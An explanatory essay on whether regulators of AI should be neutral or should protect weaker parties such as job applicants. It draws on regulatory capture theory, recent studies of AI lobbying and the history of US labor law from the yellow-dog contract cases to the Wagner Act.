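# Should AI Regulators Be Neutral or Protect Weaker Parties?

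## What neutrality and protection mean in a regulator

A regulator is a public body that a legislature empowers to oversee an industry or activity. Legislators who create one for artificial intelligence must decide how it should treat the companies that build or use AI systems and the workers, customers and bystanders those systems affect. A neutral regulator works under a law that names no favored side and requires it to apply rules evenly or to weigh all gains and losses alike. A protective regulator is legally required to advance or safeguard the interests of a named group, such as workers or consumers.

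In the United States, a regulator is usually an agency that makes rules, investigates and decides cases. Congress delegates to agencies the power to write regulations with the force of law, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* explains. Adjudication, or deciding cases, ranges from applications for public benefits to enforcement actions against people accused of breaking a rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Informal Administrative Adjudication*. Agencies normally investigate before doing either, according to the Heritage Foundation's *A Note on Administrative Agencies*. Duke Law's *Federal Administrative Law* compares agencies to legislatures when they make rules and to courts when they enforce them. This mix of roles explains much of the trouble with the word "neutral", because nearly everyone expects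 a judge to be indifferent between employers and workers, but few people expect that of a legislature.

### One complaint, two regulators

Suppose an accounts clerk applies online for a job much like the one she has done for eleven years. Her résumé has a two-year gap because of an illness. The rejection arrives within the hour, at one in the morning, and she concludes that no person read her application. She suspects that the employer's software marks applicants down for gaps, which would hurt people with disabilities most. But she has never seen her score or anyone else's, and she does not know which company wrote the software.

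Complaints like hers have already reached the courts. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to sort job applications, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, disabled and over 40 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports the accusation that the software shut a plaintiff out of more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday replies that it is a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge", and that more than 11,500 organizations use its software. A hearing on whether the case can proceed as a class action is due in March 2027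 (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

The ordinary routine of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency for job discrimination, is a fair model of how a neutral regulator would handle the clerk's complaint. EEOC's *What You Can Expect After a Charge is Filed* tells employers that a charge is not a finding of discrimination and that the agency will consider all defenses. The agency notifies the employer within ten days. It may offer mediation, which goes ahead only if both sides agree. Otherwise it usually asks the employer for a written answer and gives the applicant 30 days to respond. An investigator can demand documents and subpoena an employer who refuses. The process takes about ten months on average, according to the companion guide for applicants, EEOC's *What You Can Expect After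 You File a Charge*.

The employer might answer that the software compared skills with the job posting and did not collect information about anyone's health. The clerk would have no evidence to contradict this. If the investigator cannot find reasonable cause to believe discrimination occurred, the agency dismisses the charge, and the clerk has 90 days to file her own lawsuit.

A protective regulator would start by helping the person who complains. European countries have equality bodies, public institutions that promote equal treatment and help people who report discrimination. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1499* (2024) sets minimum standards for them, and governments had until 19 June 2026 to bring national law into line, according to the European Commission. The directive defines a victim as anyone who considers that they have experienced discrimination,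 so the clerk qualifies on the morning she is rejected. Help is free, includes advice on her particular situation, and should begin early, whether or not anyone has established that discrimination took place.

The directive also addresses the clerk's main difficulty, that victims often don't have the evidence. It requires effective rights of access to the documents an inquiry needs, which in her case would mean scores and software settings. If those show that applicants with gaps ranked lower across the board, the equality body can use them to establish a presumption of discrimination, which the employer must then disprove. She need not go to court alone, because every country must let the body sue on victims' behalf, join their cases in support, or bring a case in its own name.

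Both regulators might well reach the same finding when the case file is complete. They differ when the file contains little evidence, which is usually how a complaint starts when an outsider files it about software she cannot inspect. Neither real institution is purely neutral or purely protective. The EEOC can itself sue an employer when settlement talks fail. Equality bodies are supposed to act impartially when conducting inquiries or assessing cases, and a country may assign victim support to one body and decisions to another.

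### Three meanings of neutrality

People who call for a neutral regulator may want it to treat the parties to a case impartially, to give equal weight to everyone's gains and losses, or to accept the existing distribution of power as its starting point. An argument for one of these does not necessarily support the others.

We ask judges to be impartial between the parties. The philosopher Bernard Gert, whose analysis appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), holds that a person is impartial toward a group in some respect if her actions in that respect are not affected by which members gain or lose. On this account, to ask whether a regulator is impartial, we have to specify toward whom and in what respect. Brad Hooker, a philosopher also cited in the entry, points out that a rule can favor someone and still be applied impartially. A rule that parents must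 look after their own children is partial in content, but an official can apply it equally to all parents. So an official can impartially enforce a statute that puts the burden of proof on employers, provided she puts the same burden on an employer she likes.

Equal weight has a different ancestry. Henry Sidgwick thought it self-evident that one person's good matters no more than another's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". A regulator in this spirit adds up the effects on everybody, shareholders included. Take invented figures: a screening tool saves employers $3 million a year and costs wrongly rejected applicants $2 million in wages. If the choice is to keep the tool or ban it, and dollars are the measure, the tool stays. The clerk could have an airtight case and still lose, where an impartial judge applying a ban on discrimination would have to find for her. William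 Godwin accepted this kind of result in 1793, when he argued that a rescuer at a fire should save an archbishop whose books would benefit thousands and leave the chambermaid. Everyone's interests counted equally in his sum, and she still burned. (A regulator that counted well-being instead of dollars might come out the other way, since a lost month's pay hurts a clerk more than it hurts a thousand shareholders who split the same amount.)

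Accepting the existing distribution of power is harder to see because it looks like doing nothing. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) quotes an example from Alan Montefiore in which two children appeal to their father to take sides in a quarrel. The older, stronger child wins whether the father stays out or gives both the same help. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used the example to separate neutrality from fairness, because the father is neutral but unfair to the younger child.

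Raz went further and argued that whether an act is neutral depends on the baseline used, and that there is no rational ground for preferring one baseline to another. His example was Uruguay during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay traded with neither, but it might have been able to sell a useful commodity that only one of them lacked. Withholding the goods could count as staying neutral or as hindering the side that needed them. Wojciech Sadurski replied that the parties' rational expectations determine the baseline, since a country that was not counting on Uruguay loses nothing when Uruguay stays away. Iwasa objects that expectations vary with people's assumptions. Sadurski's answer seems to me stronger for regulators than for countries at war, because everyone can learn from a published statute what help to expect. But the legislature has then chosen the baseline, and the dispute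 was about how to choose it.

American constitutional lawyers have had a similar dispute over *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Cass Sunstein argued that judges of that era treated the market, as the common law had arranged it, as a natural baseline, so a limit on hours looked to them like taking sides. Bernstein's *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003) disputes this account of what the judges believed. The clerk's problem remains whichever of them is right. If a regulator asks each side to prove its claims with the evidence it already holds, the scoring records stay with the employer. The employer would see an order to disclose them as a favor to the clerk, but without one, she would think the regulator was favoring the employer.

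A regulator can have one kind of neutrality without the others. A wage inspector who enforces a minimum wage on every employer alike is impartial, but the law she enforces changes the bargain in workers' favor and disregards what employers lose. Officials who count everyone's dollars equally may rule against a company mainly because the precedent will save money elsewhere, and that is not very impartial toward the company. An agency that never questions how a signed contract was reached accepts the existing distribution of power without weighing anyone's gains or losses, and its staff could still favor some parties when deciding which contracts to enforce first.

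### What makes a party weaker

The weaker party in a relationship is the side with less information, money, organization or ability to walk away. These often go together, but the remedy depends on which one is missing. For example, disclosure does little for a person who already knows the terms are bad but has to accept them.

Workers often know a good deal about their employer, and they see one another every day, so they can organize. But they cannot easily leave, because they would lose their income, and they may be punished if they stay and complain. The Council of the European Union lists fear of reprisals among the reasons that discrimination goes unreported. Job applicants, by contrast, can walk away from any one employer, but they have no colleagues to organize with, and if many employers use the same screening software, the same system may assess them again elsewhere.

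Consumers can usually take their business elsewhere, but each of them loses too little to fight over. If a pricing algorithm overcharges two million customers by $6 each, the company gains $12 million and no single customer has a reason to call a lawyer. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) warn that a system built mainly on lawsuits after the fact may undercompensate people like these, whose harms are small individually but significant in total, as well as individuals who cannot afford a lawyer.

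Members of the general public can be harmed by an AI company they never dealt with, so they have no contract to refuse. Someone living near a failed power grid, or reading news distorted by a fabricated video, may not know that the company played a part. Even people with a direct grievance often do not know where to take it. In an EU survey that the directive cites, 71% of respondents from ethnic or immigrant minorities were unaware of any organization that supports victims of discrimination.

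Whether a party is weak depends on whom it is dealing with. A small firm that buys hiring software is stronger than a clerk who applies for a job there but probably weaker than the software's vendor. The firm may also understand how the software scores applicants no better than the clerk does.

### The short case for each

One argument for a neutral regulator is that an employer will hand over its scoring data more readily to an investigator who has not already taken the applicant's side. A finding against the employer also carries more weight if the investigator could have found the other way. A regulator also has reason to consider companies' compliance costs, since Curl and Rozenshtein note that developers typically pass them on to consumers. They add that restricting automated systems may return decisions to humans who have biases of their own, with a loss of speed and perhaps of accuracy.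 Besides, the legislature has already protected the applicant by banning discrimination. If the agency then favors her when applying the ban, it counts her weakness twice. It may also disadvantage the applicant who got the job, who is no more powerful than she is.

Defenders of a protective mandate answer that the company takes part from the start, with its lawyers, its engineers and the only copy of the records. Treating such unequal parties equally leads to the result that Montefiore's father got. A ban on discrimination does little for someone who cannot find out whether it applies to her, so she needs help with evidence and lawyers to use it. Labor law has long relied on this reasoning. The Wagner Act of 1935 cited workers' unequal bargaining power as a ground for protecting their right to organize. Even if the statute doesn't name a party to protect, the regulator may not stay neutral,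 because daily contact with the industry can draw it toward the firms it oversees, a process known as regulatory capture.

### Where a tilt can sit

A legislature does not have to settle the matter once for the whole institution. It can place a tilt, or leave one out, in each of these parts:

- Objective: the statute can name whose interests the regulator serves, or several aims at once, as the EU AI Act does with innovation and fundamental rights.
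- Staff and advocates: the regulator can employ people whose job is to argue one side's case before a decision-maker, or only people who hear both.
- Burden of proof: a rule decides which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question.
- Appointments and money: whoever picks the leaders, can dismiss them and sets the budget has a hold on everything above.

The settings need not match. Equality bodies have a protective objective and are formally independent of government. Yet *National Equality Bodies* (2024), a brochure from Equinet, the network most of them belong to, describes political attacks on their leaders in many countries, weak guarantees over appointments, and budgets too small for the work. It also reports that some governments have cut these budgets more deeply than those of other public institutions. The clerk may therefore have a right to free help but wait a long time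 to get it.

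## How regulators come to favor the firms they regulate

Defenders of a protective mandate expect regulatory capture to pull a neutral agency toward industry, though other special interests can capture an agency too. Capture doesn't require bribery or even dishonest officials. Most explanations of it start with who has an incentive to take part in the agency's decisions.

### Five firms and 100 million users

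Suppose five companies sell AI assistants, and a proposed rule would let them charge a little more by making it harder for customers to take their data to a competitor. Each company would gain $20 million, and each of their 100 million users would lose $2. The companies would gain $100 million in total and the users would lose $200 million, so the rule should be rejected if every dollar counts equally.

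Suppose a lobbying campaign for the rule costs $10 million. Any one of the five firms could pay for it alone and still come out $10 million ahead. To match that spending, the users would need to collect the full $2 from five million people. Each user would do better to let the others pay, since the rule's failure saves her $2 whether or not she contributed. Even reading the rule would take time worth more than $2 to her.

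The economist Mancur Olson set out this logic in 1965. It predicts who will lobby, but not who will win. The five companies could still lose, because the users all have votes and a sixth company hoping to lure them away would have a large stake in stopping the rule. But if the sixth company does not exist yet, the officials who write the rule may hear only from the other five.

### What industries want from the state

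The Chicago economist George Stigler built a general theory on this reasoning in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). His central claim was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then gets most of the benefit.

George Stigler argued that an industry can seek four things from the state: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on rival products, and fixed prices. He thought industries usually prefer barriers to cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would share it. By his estimate, US quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, though $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry equally well. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not admitted any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

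In return for these favors, the industry gives politicians the votes and money they need. A legislator who refuses ten industries makes determined enemies of them all and gets little thanks from the public, because each favor costs most voters too little for them to notice.

Stigler's own tests gave the theory modest support. One used state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railroads specialized in long hauls and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His other main test, on when states began to license eleven occupations, gave weaker support. More than half of the estimated effects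 were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust".

Economists of Stigler's day often criticized the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, for favoring the railroads. Stigler thought this made as much sense as criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries. To get a different commission, he wrote, reformers would have to change its political support and reward commissioners for something other than their services to the carriers. If he was right, a law telling an agency to protect workers will do little unless someone with power keeps pushing for that protection.

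Even sympathetic readers think Stigler went too far. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago center named after him, lists five weaknesses in his article, the first being that "Stigler overclaims". His colleague Sam Peltzman defends a less absolute version, summarized in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which a rule can improve health or safety and still help large firms against small ones. Drug companies must prove that a new drug is safe and effective, which established companies can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs drove many smaller banks out of business.

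### The regulator who keeps quiet

Stigler said little about what happens inside the agency. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) based their model on information that the agency has and Congress lacks.

A monopoly firm in their model has either low or high costs, and at first only the firm knows which. Congress covers the firm's costs and wants to leave it no more profit than necessary. But a low-cost firm can claim high costs and keep the difference, so Congress relies on an agency to investigate. The agency sometimes finds proof of the true costs and sometimes finds nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it has and tell Congress that the search failed.

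If the agency finds proof that the firm's costs are high, the firm does not care whether Congress sees it, because it earns no extra profit either way. If the proof shows that costs are low, disclosure would eliminate the firm's extra profit, so the firm will reward the agency for withholding it. Laffont and Tirole list several inducements: the hope of a later job, personal friendships, the industry's restraint in criticizing the agency in public, and pressure from elected officials whose campaigns the industry funds. Cash is seldom used. With these indirect favors, the firm spends more than a dollar to give an official a dollar's worth of benefit.

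Write Φ for the extra profit at stake, 1 + λ for what the firm spends per dollar of benefit to the official, and *b* for a bonus that Congress pays the agency for proof. The agency will disclose if

(1 + λ) × *b* ≥ Φ

If a firm would make an extra $12 million in profit and must spend $1.50 to give the agency each dollar's worth of favors, it can offer favors worth at most $8 million. Congress must therefore pay the agency at least $8 million for the proof.

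Few legislatures would pay officials a bonus of that size. Congress can also make Φ smaller by giving a firm that claims high costs less reward for cutting them, so that a low-cost firm gains less from pretending its costs are high. In the model, Congress does some of both, and the agency then reports honestly. No favors change hands, but the public still pays for the threat of them through the bonuses and higher prices.

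The model concerns prices, but AI regulators can be in the same position. An agency that tested the software that rejected the accounts clerk might be the only body outside the vendor to know that the software marks applicants down for gaps in their résumés. If the agency said nothing, the vendor would benefit a good deal, and the clerk would never learn that there had been anything to disclose.

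### Too little information and too much

Information capture is the influence firms gain because a regulator depends on them for technical information. The simplest form is scarcity, where the regulator lacks information because the company decides which records to share, as in the clerk's case.

The law professor Wendy Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes the opposite problem, in which the agency gets too much information. Before making a rule, an American agency normally publishes a proposal, invites written comments and must consider them. Wagner points out that nothing in administrative law limits how much information participants can submit. Court requirements meant to keep decisions in the open give participants a reason to submit everything they have. A company can afford to send 900 pages of technical appendices. A consumer group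 with two staff members cannot answer them in 60 days, so it may drop out, leaving the agency to settle the details with the company.

Keeping industry at a distance also has drawbacks. Reiss (2014) objects that calling close relations between regulator and industry "capture" condemns them in advance and hides their benefits. Industry usually has information that nobody else has, and will share more of it with a friendly regulator. In the formal model in *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, firms produce more useful information if it can sway the regulator, so a regulator whom nobody can influence may know less and decide worse. Both points support the worry that companies will share less with a protective agency, though an agency with strong powers to demand documents needs their goodwill less.

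### Careers and a shared outlook

Officials often leave for jobs in the industry they oversaw, and firms can use the prospect of these jobs to encourage leniency. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former Assistant Secretary of Defense, who warned that a procurement officer who is too hard on contractors may damage his chances of a second career. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why a firm might prefer job offers to bribes. A bribe has to stay secret, but when a firm hires a lenient regulator, everyone still at the agency can see that it rewards leniency. In the paper's model, though, a total ban on such jobs usually does worse than a rule that allows or forbids them based on what the regulator reported.

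Regulators may also come to see the world as the industry does, perhaps without knowing it. They spend their days with the industry's engineers and lawyers and pick up their vocabulary and sense of what is practical. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture in his chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014).

The idea that regulators come to favor the firms they regulate is older than the theory of regulatory capture. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the young Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that as the commission aged, it would become more inclined "to take the business and railroad view of things". Writers on capture have quoted the letter ever since. Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves less than those writers suppose, because it shows only what one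 lawyer with a stake in the matter expected to happen.

Firms may use any of these channels to reduce regulation, as well as to obtain the protective kind that Stigler described. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms get an agency to weaken its rules or neglect to enforce them. They think it accounts for most of the alarm about capture in recent decades.

### What studies of AI policy have found

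Corrosive capture was also the main worry in an early study of American AI policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts about what capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. The experts mostly feared that the country would end up with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or shaping which questions policymakers take up, as a channel of influence. Thirteen named advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the management of information. Cultural capture through the industry's status and capture of the media each came up in seven interviews. These counts are a useful guide to where to look for capture, but they reflect what well-placed people suspected in 2024 and can't be used to measure how often they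 were right.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, ranging from lobbying and revolving-door jobs to hype and retaliation against whistleblowers. The team built the list from earlier research and ten months of weekly meetings in which seven experts discussed reports about AI regulation. They then found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Efforts to shape public debate were common, as was "elusion of law", the team's term for practices such as ignoring privacy or copyright rules or stretching their meaning. The most frequent justification, which appeared in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

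The count depends heavily on which articles the team read. Twenty-five came from a private forum where researchers had been sharing news, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around the negotiations on the EU AI Act and three global AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum's articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Coding the articles also required judgment. Two people read each one separately, and at first they listed exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion. Several mechanisms on the list also differ from capture as other scholars use the word. For example, a company can break copyright law without changing what any regulator does. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs.

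Lobbying disclosures don't show how much is spent on AI, because organizations that lobby Congress must report their spending and the issues they raised, but not how much they spent on each issue. Election money is easier to trace. Birhane and colleagues report that Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election, and that backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman pledged tens of millions to a super PAC, a political committee that can spend without limit. Musk also has rocket and car businesses, so his donations may not have been about AI, and a pledge doesn't show that the donor got anything in return. Still, sums like these fit Olson's prediction about which side will find the money.

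By contrast, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the AI studies, points against one channel of influence, in which companies use comments to bury regulators in technical evidence. The study used language models to extract every source cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal dockets, the public files for proposed rules and requests for information. It then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length. Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals, whereas they should have cited the most if they were trying to bury regulators in evidence. Civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses cited mostly websites.

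Tran and colleagues conclude that information capture probably does not happen through comments alone. That seems right for citations, but three features of the study limit how far the conclusion generalizes.

- Trade associations formed a separate category. They cited 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses, and legal sources at more than three times the business rate. Firms may leave the footnotes to the associations that represent them.
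- A company can describe how its own system works without citing anything, and that is the information an agency is least able to get elsewhere.
- By holding length constant, the comparison sets aside sheer volume, which is the heart of Wagner's complaint.

The study also left out more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and it did not measure whether any comment changed a rule. Earlier research on that question is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's 2026 analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the places where they cited a comment. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups while rejecting their requests, which helped build a record that could survive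 in court.

### What it takes to prove capture

A rule that pleases an industry may still be a good rule. Carpenter and Moss complain that Stigler taught a generation of economists to infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Almost any regulation benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them. Their example is the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who noted that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to cotton dust limits once they complied with them. He inferred that the firms liked having a barrier against newcomers. They could equally have stopped because of inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or broad public support for the limits.

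Carpenter, a political scientist, sets a stricter test with Moss. Anyone who claims that capture has occurred should:

- state what the public interest required, in a form that evidence could prove wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry acted to bring this about, intended to, and was effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move.

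None of the three AI studies meets that standard. Wei and colleagues report expert opinion about possible outcomes and channels of influence, but they did not trace changes in any policy. Birhane and colleagues gathered many reports of companies' actions, and sometimes of their motives, but did not measure whether policy changed after each action. Tran and colleagues know exactly what businesses submitted, but not what resulted from the submissions.

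Birhane and colleagues mention in passing the closest thing to a test case, the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Industry took part, and they report that each draft was weaker than the last until protections for human rights became optional. A researcher could compare the drafts with the companies' written requests, and then ask whether the AI Act's stated aim of protecting fundamental rights called for the stronger text.

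Carpenter and Moss set a high standard of proof for capture, and they accept that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases. They doubt that even the Civil Aeronautics Board, perhaps the best-documented American example, fully meets the standard. The model of the silent agency suggests why such proof is hard to find. If capture works by hiding evidence, researchers can't see it any more than Congress can, so a lack of proof is only weak evidence that an agency has not been captured. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* notes that nobody has produced an index of which US agencies are most captured.

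The first part of the test matters most for the choice between neutrality and protection. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring the public interest by the aims Congress wrote into the statute. By that measure, an agency with a duty to protect job applicants has visibly drifted if its rules come to suit software vendors. An agency with a duty to "balance" the interests of applicants and vendors could defend nearly any result as a balance. A protective mandate may therefore make capture easier to detect, whether or not it makes capture less likely. A neutral statute could do the same if it were specific enough, for instance if it required every employer to release an applicant's score within 30 days.

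### A counterweight or a bigger prize

Advocates of protection base their case on the calculation about the five firms. They argue that if companies supply most of the information, the lobbyists and the future jobs, a formally neutral agency will gradually come to favor them, and the law should counter this by favoring weaker parties. It could write that protection into the agency's objective or give consumer advocates a formal role in its decisions.

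Skeptics agree with much of this account but reject the proposed remedy. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues that new statutes and agencies for AI would fall under the influence of large technology companies, because the benefits of a badly designed rule go to a few incumbents while its costs are spread over everyone else. Dickinson would rather leave AI to general law, such as the rules on fraud and negligence, which judges apply to all industries. On this argument, giving an agency more power gives companies more reason to capture it. If every AI company must pass a $3 million annual audit, a firm with $10 billion in revenue can easily afford it, but a startup with $4 million may close. The large firm might then support the audit in the name of consumer protection.

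This objection applies more to some powers than to others. The startup closes because the agency can shut firms out of the market, and it would also close if a neutral agency held that power. An agency with a mandate to protect applicants and powers to demand records and bring lawsuits gives incumbents much less to use against newcomers. Capture also does not mean that the public would be better off without the agency. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, in which the public would do better with no regulation or a completely new regime, from weak capture, in which industry reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They suspect that weak capture is common.

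A counterweight to a firm's influence can end up helping the firm. Laffont and Tirole added environmentalists to their model, as a group harmed by the firm's pollution. When Congress knew less about costs, the firm earned more but produced less, and so polluted less. Both groups therefore gained from the agency's silence, and stronger environmentalists made the firm richer. This result assumes that Congress cannot shut the firm down. Consumers who wanted more output had no reason to pay for the agency's silence, because disclosure lowered prices. A counterweight is therefore more likely to work if the group it favors gains from disclosure, as job applicants usually would.

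To test the two positions, researchers would need to compare protective and neutral agencies that have similar powers and budgets and oversee the same kind of company. If several states gave such agencies authority over hiring software, researchers could record what vendors asked for at the start and how much of it each agency had granted five years later. If the advocates are right, the neutral agencies will have granted more of the vendors' requests, and applicants will have won fewer valid complaints in those states. If the skeptics are right, the protective agencies will have granted at least as much, and small vendors will have left their states while applicants fared no better.

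Even that comparison could mislead, because a state that chooses a protective agency probably already has stronger unions and consumer groups, which might have kept a neutral agency from favoring firms too. A more useful case would be a single agency whose mandate changed while the industries it regulated stayed much the same. Congress made such a change to American labor law in 1947.

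## How American labor law moved from protection toward balance

Before 1935, American judges gave workers and employers identical rights without considering what each side could do with them. The Wagner Act of 1935, formally the National Labor Relations Act, replaced this formal equality with protection for workers who wanted to bargain with their employer as a group. In 1947 Congress moved the law closer to balance with the Taft-Hartley Act, which kept the agency that enforced the Wagner Act but had it police unions as well as employers.

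### An equal right to walk away

In the late nineteenth century, many employers made workers promise not to join a union. Critics called these agreements yellow-dog contracts. Congress banned them on interstate railroads in 1898 and made it a crime to fire a railroad worker for belonging to a union. In 1906 William Adair, a master mechanic at the Louisville and Nashville Railroad, fired a locomotive fireman named O. B. Coppage for that reason, and a federal court fined Adair $100.

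In *Adair v. United States* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It reasoned that because the fireman could quit for any reason, including a dislike of working beside non-union men, the railroad could dismiss him for any reason. The Court held that the two sides had "equality of right", which Congress could not disturb.

The question came up again in Kansas, where another man named Coppage was the boss. T. B. Coppage, a railroad superintendent, told a switchman named Hedges to leave the Switchmen's Union or lose his job. Leaving would have cost Hedges $1,500 in union insurance benefits. He refused, Coppage fired him, and Kansas convicted Coppage under a 1903 law against such demands. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Coppage in *Coppage v. State of Kansas* (1915).

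The Kansas judges had observed that workers usually cannot afford to be as independent as employers when they bargain. Justice Mahlon Pitney, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court majority, did not dispute this. He answered that where people own property, some will own more than others, so anyone who upholds property and free contract must accept the resulting "inequalities of fortune" as legitimate. He wrote that a state could restrict contracts to protect health, safety or morals, but not merely to equalize bargaining power.

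Pitney was impartial in the sense that he gave unions and employers the same freedom. He reasoned that because a union could refuse to admit anyone who would work beside non-members, an employer could refuse to keep anyone who belonged to a union. But Hedges had more at stake in losing his job than the railroad did in losing one switchman.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented in both cases. In the Kansas case, he wrote that a worker might reasonably believe that only a union could get him a fair contract, and that the law could act on that belief to establish "the equality of position between the parties in which liberty of contract begins". In the earlier case, according to EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Ruling Allows Yellow-Dog Contracts*, he had argued that the growth of railroad unions would by itself have justified the 1898 law. Justice William Day, who also dissented in the Kansas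 case, listed similar statutes in 13 other states and Puerto Rico and expected the ruling to invalidate them all.

### Was the market a neutral baseline?

Cass Sunstein made his argument about natural baselines in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987), a much-cited attack on the kind of neutrality that Pitney practiced. David Bernstein's *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* divides Sunstein's argument into three historical claims: that the justices saw the common law as part of nature, that they tried to preserve the existing distribution of wealth, and that the Court changed course once it recognized that it had been wrong to treat government inaction as neutral.

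In Sunstein's view, the state was always involved in the dispute between Hedges and the railroad, because judges enforced the railroad's property rights and contracts. According to a Cato Institute article, federal courts held that yellow-dog contracts were binding and that strikers who defied a court order to return to work were in contempt. A law protecting Hedges would have replaced one set of public rules with another, whereas Pitney saw it as an intrusion on a private bargain.

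Bernstein calls all three of Sunstein's claims demonstrably incorrect, and parts of the Kansas opinion support him. Pitney started from the premise that the Constitution protects liberty and property, and that inequality follows from protecting them. A judge could believe this while knowing that people had written the law of property. Pitney also cited with approval a decision that upheld limits on miners' hours. Such limits cost employers money, so a Court determined to preserve the existing distribution should have struck them down too.

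Sunstein (2003), in *Reply*, conceded that his article was not legal history. He called Bernstein's response extremely valuable but thought it incomplete because it did not specify how the Court understood the police power, a state's general authority to legislate for the public welfare. On this point the Kansas opinion supports Sunstein. Pitney accepted many public purposes but ruled out shifting bargaining power. *Against Lochner* (2018), by a Yale law professor, uses the same passage to argue that the Court objected to redistribution from employers to employees. Bernstein may be right about what the justices believed, but a court that permits every purpose except shifting bargaining power has made the existing balance its baseline, whatever its reasons.

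Moreno (2008) defends the old law on different grounds, arguing that it never denied workers freedom of association and that unions always enjoyed at least some legal favoritism. Pitney did affirm the right to join a union, and he added that a worker who had promised not to join one could join after quitting.

### How the Wagner Act worked

Congress first tried a weaker law, the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, which promised workers the right to organize without interference but lacked enforcement powers. Many employers responded by setting up their own unions, which were unlikely to ask for more than management wanted to give. *The Forgotten History of the Wagner Act*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, cites a union leader's estimate that 400 companies did so within a year. After the Supreme Court struck down the 1933 law, Congress passed a stronger bill by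 Senator Robert Wagner of New York.

The new Act opened with findings that workers lacked "actual liberty of contract" while employers had organized themselves into corporations, and that this "inequality of bargaining power" depressed wages and worsened economic slumps. Congress had adopted Holmes's view that a bargain is free only if the parties are in roughly equal positions.

The Act then banned five practices, all of them by employers. An employer could not:

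- interfere with workers who were organizing, or coerce them;
- dominate or finance a union;
- use hiring, firing or working conditions to discourage union membership;
- punish a worker for filing a charge or testifying;
- refuse to bargain with the representatives the workers had chosen.

A new agency, the National Labor Relations Board, heard complaints about these practices and ran elections. Suppose 400 people work at a plant and 230 of them vote for a union. The union then represents all 400, including the 170 who voted against it, and the employer must bargain with it in good faith. But the employer does not have to agree to anything, and the Board does not set wages. If talks fail, the workers can strike, and the outcome depends on which side can hold out longer.

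The Board's remedies were mild. It could order an employer to stop a practice or to rehire a worker with back pay, minus whatever the worker had earned elsewhere, but it could not impose fines. If a fired organizer had been making $1,000 a week, found another job at $800, and waited 50 weeks for a ruling, her old employer would owe her $10,000. That could cost the employer less than a union would have, if the firing had scared her colleagues out of voting for one.

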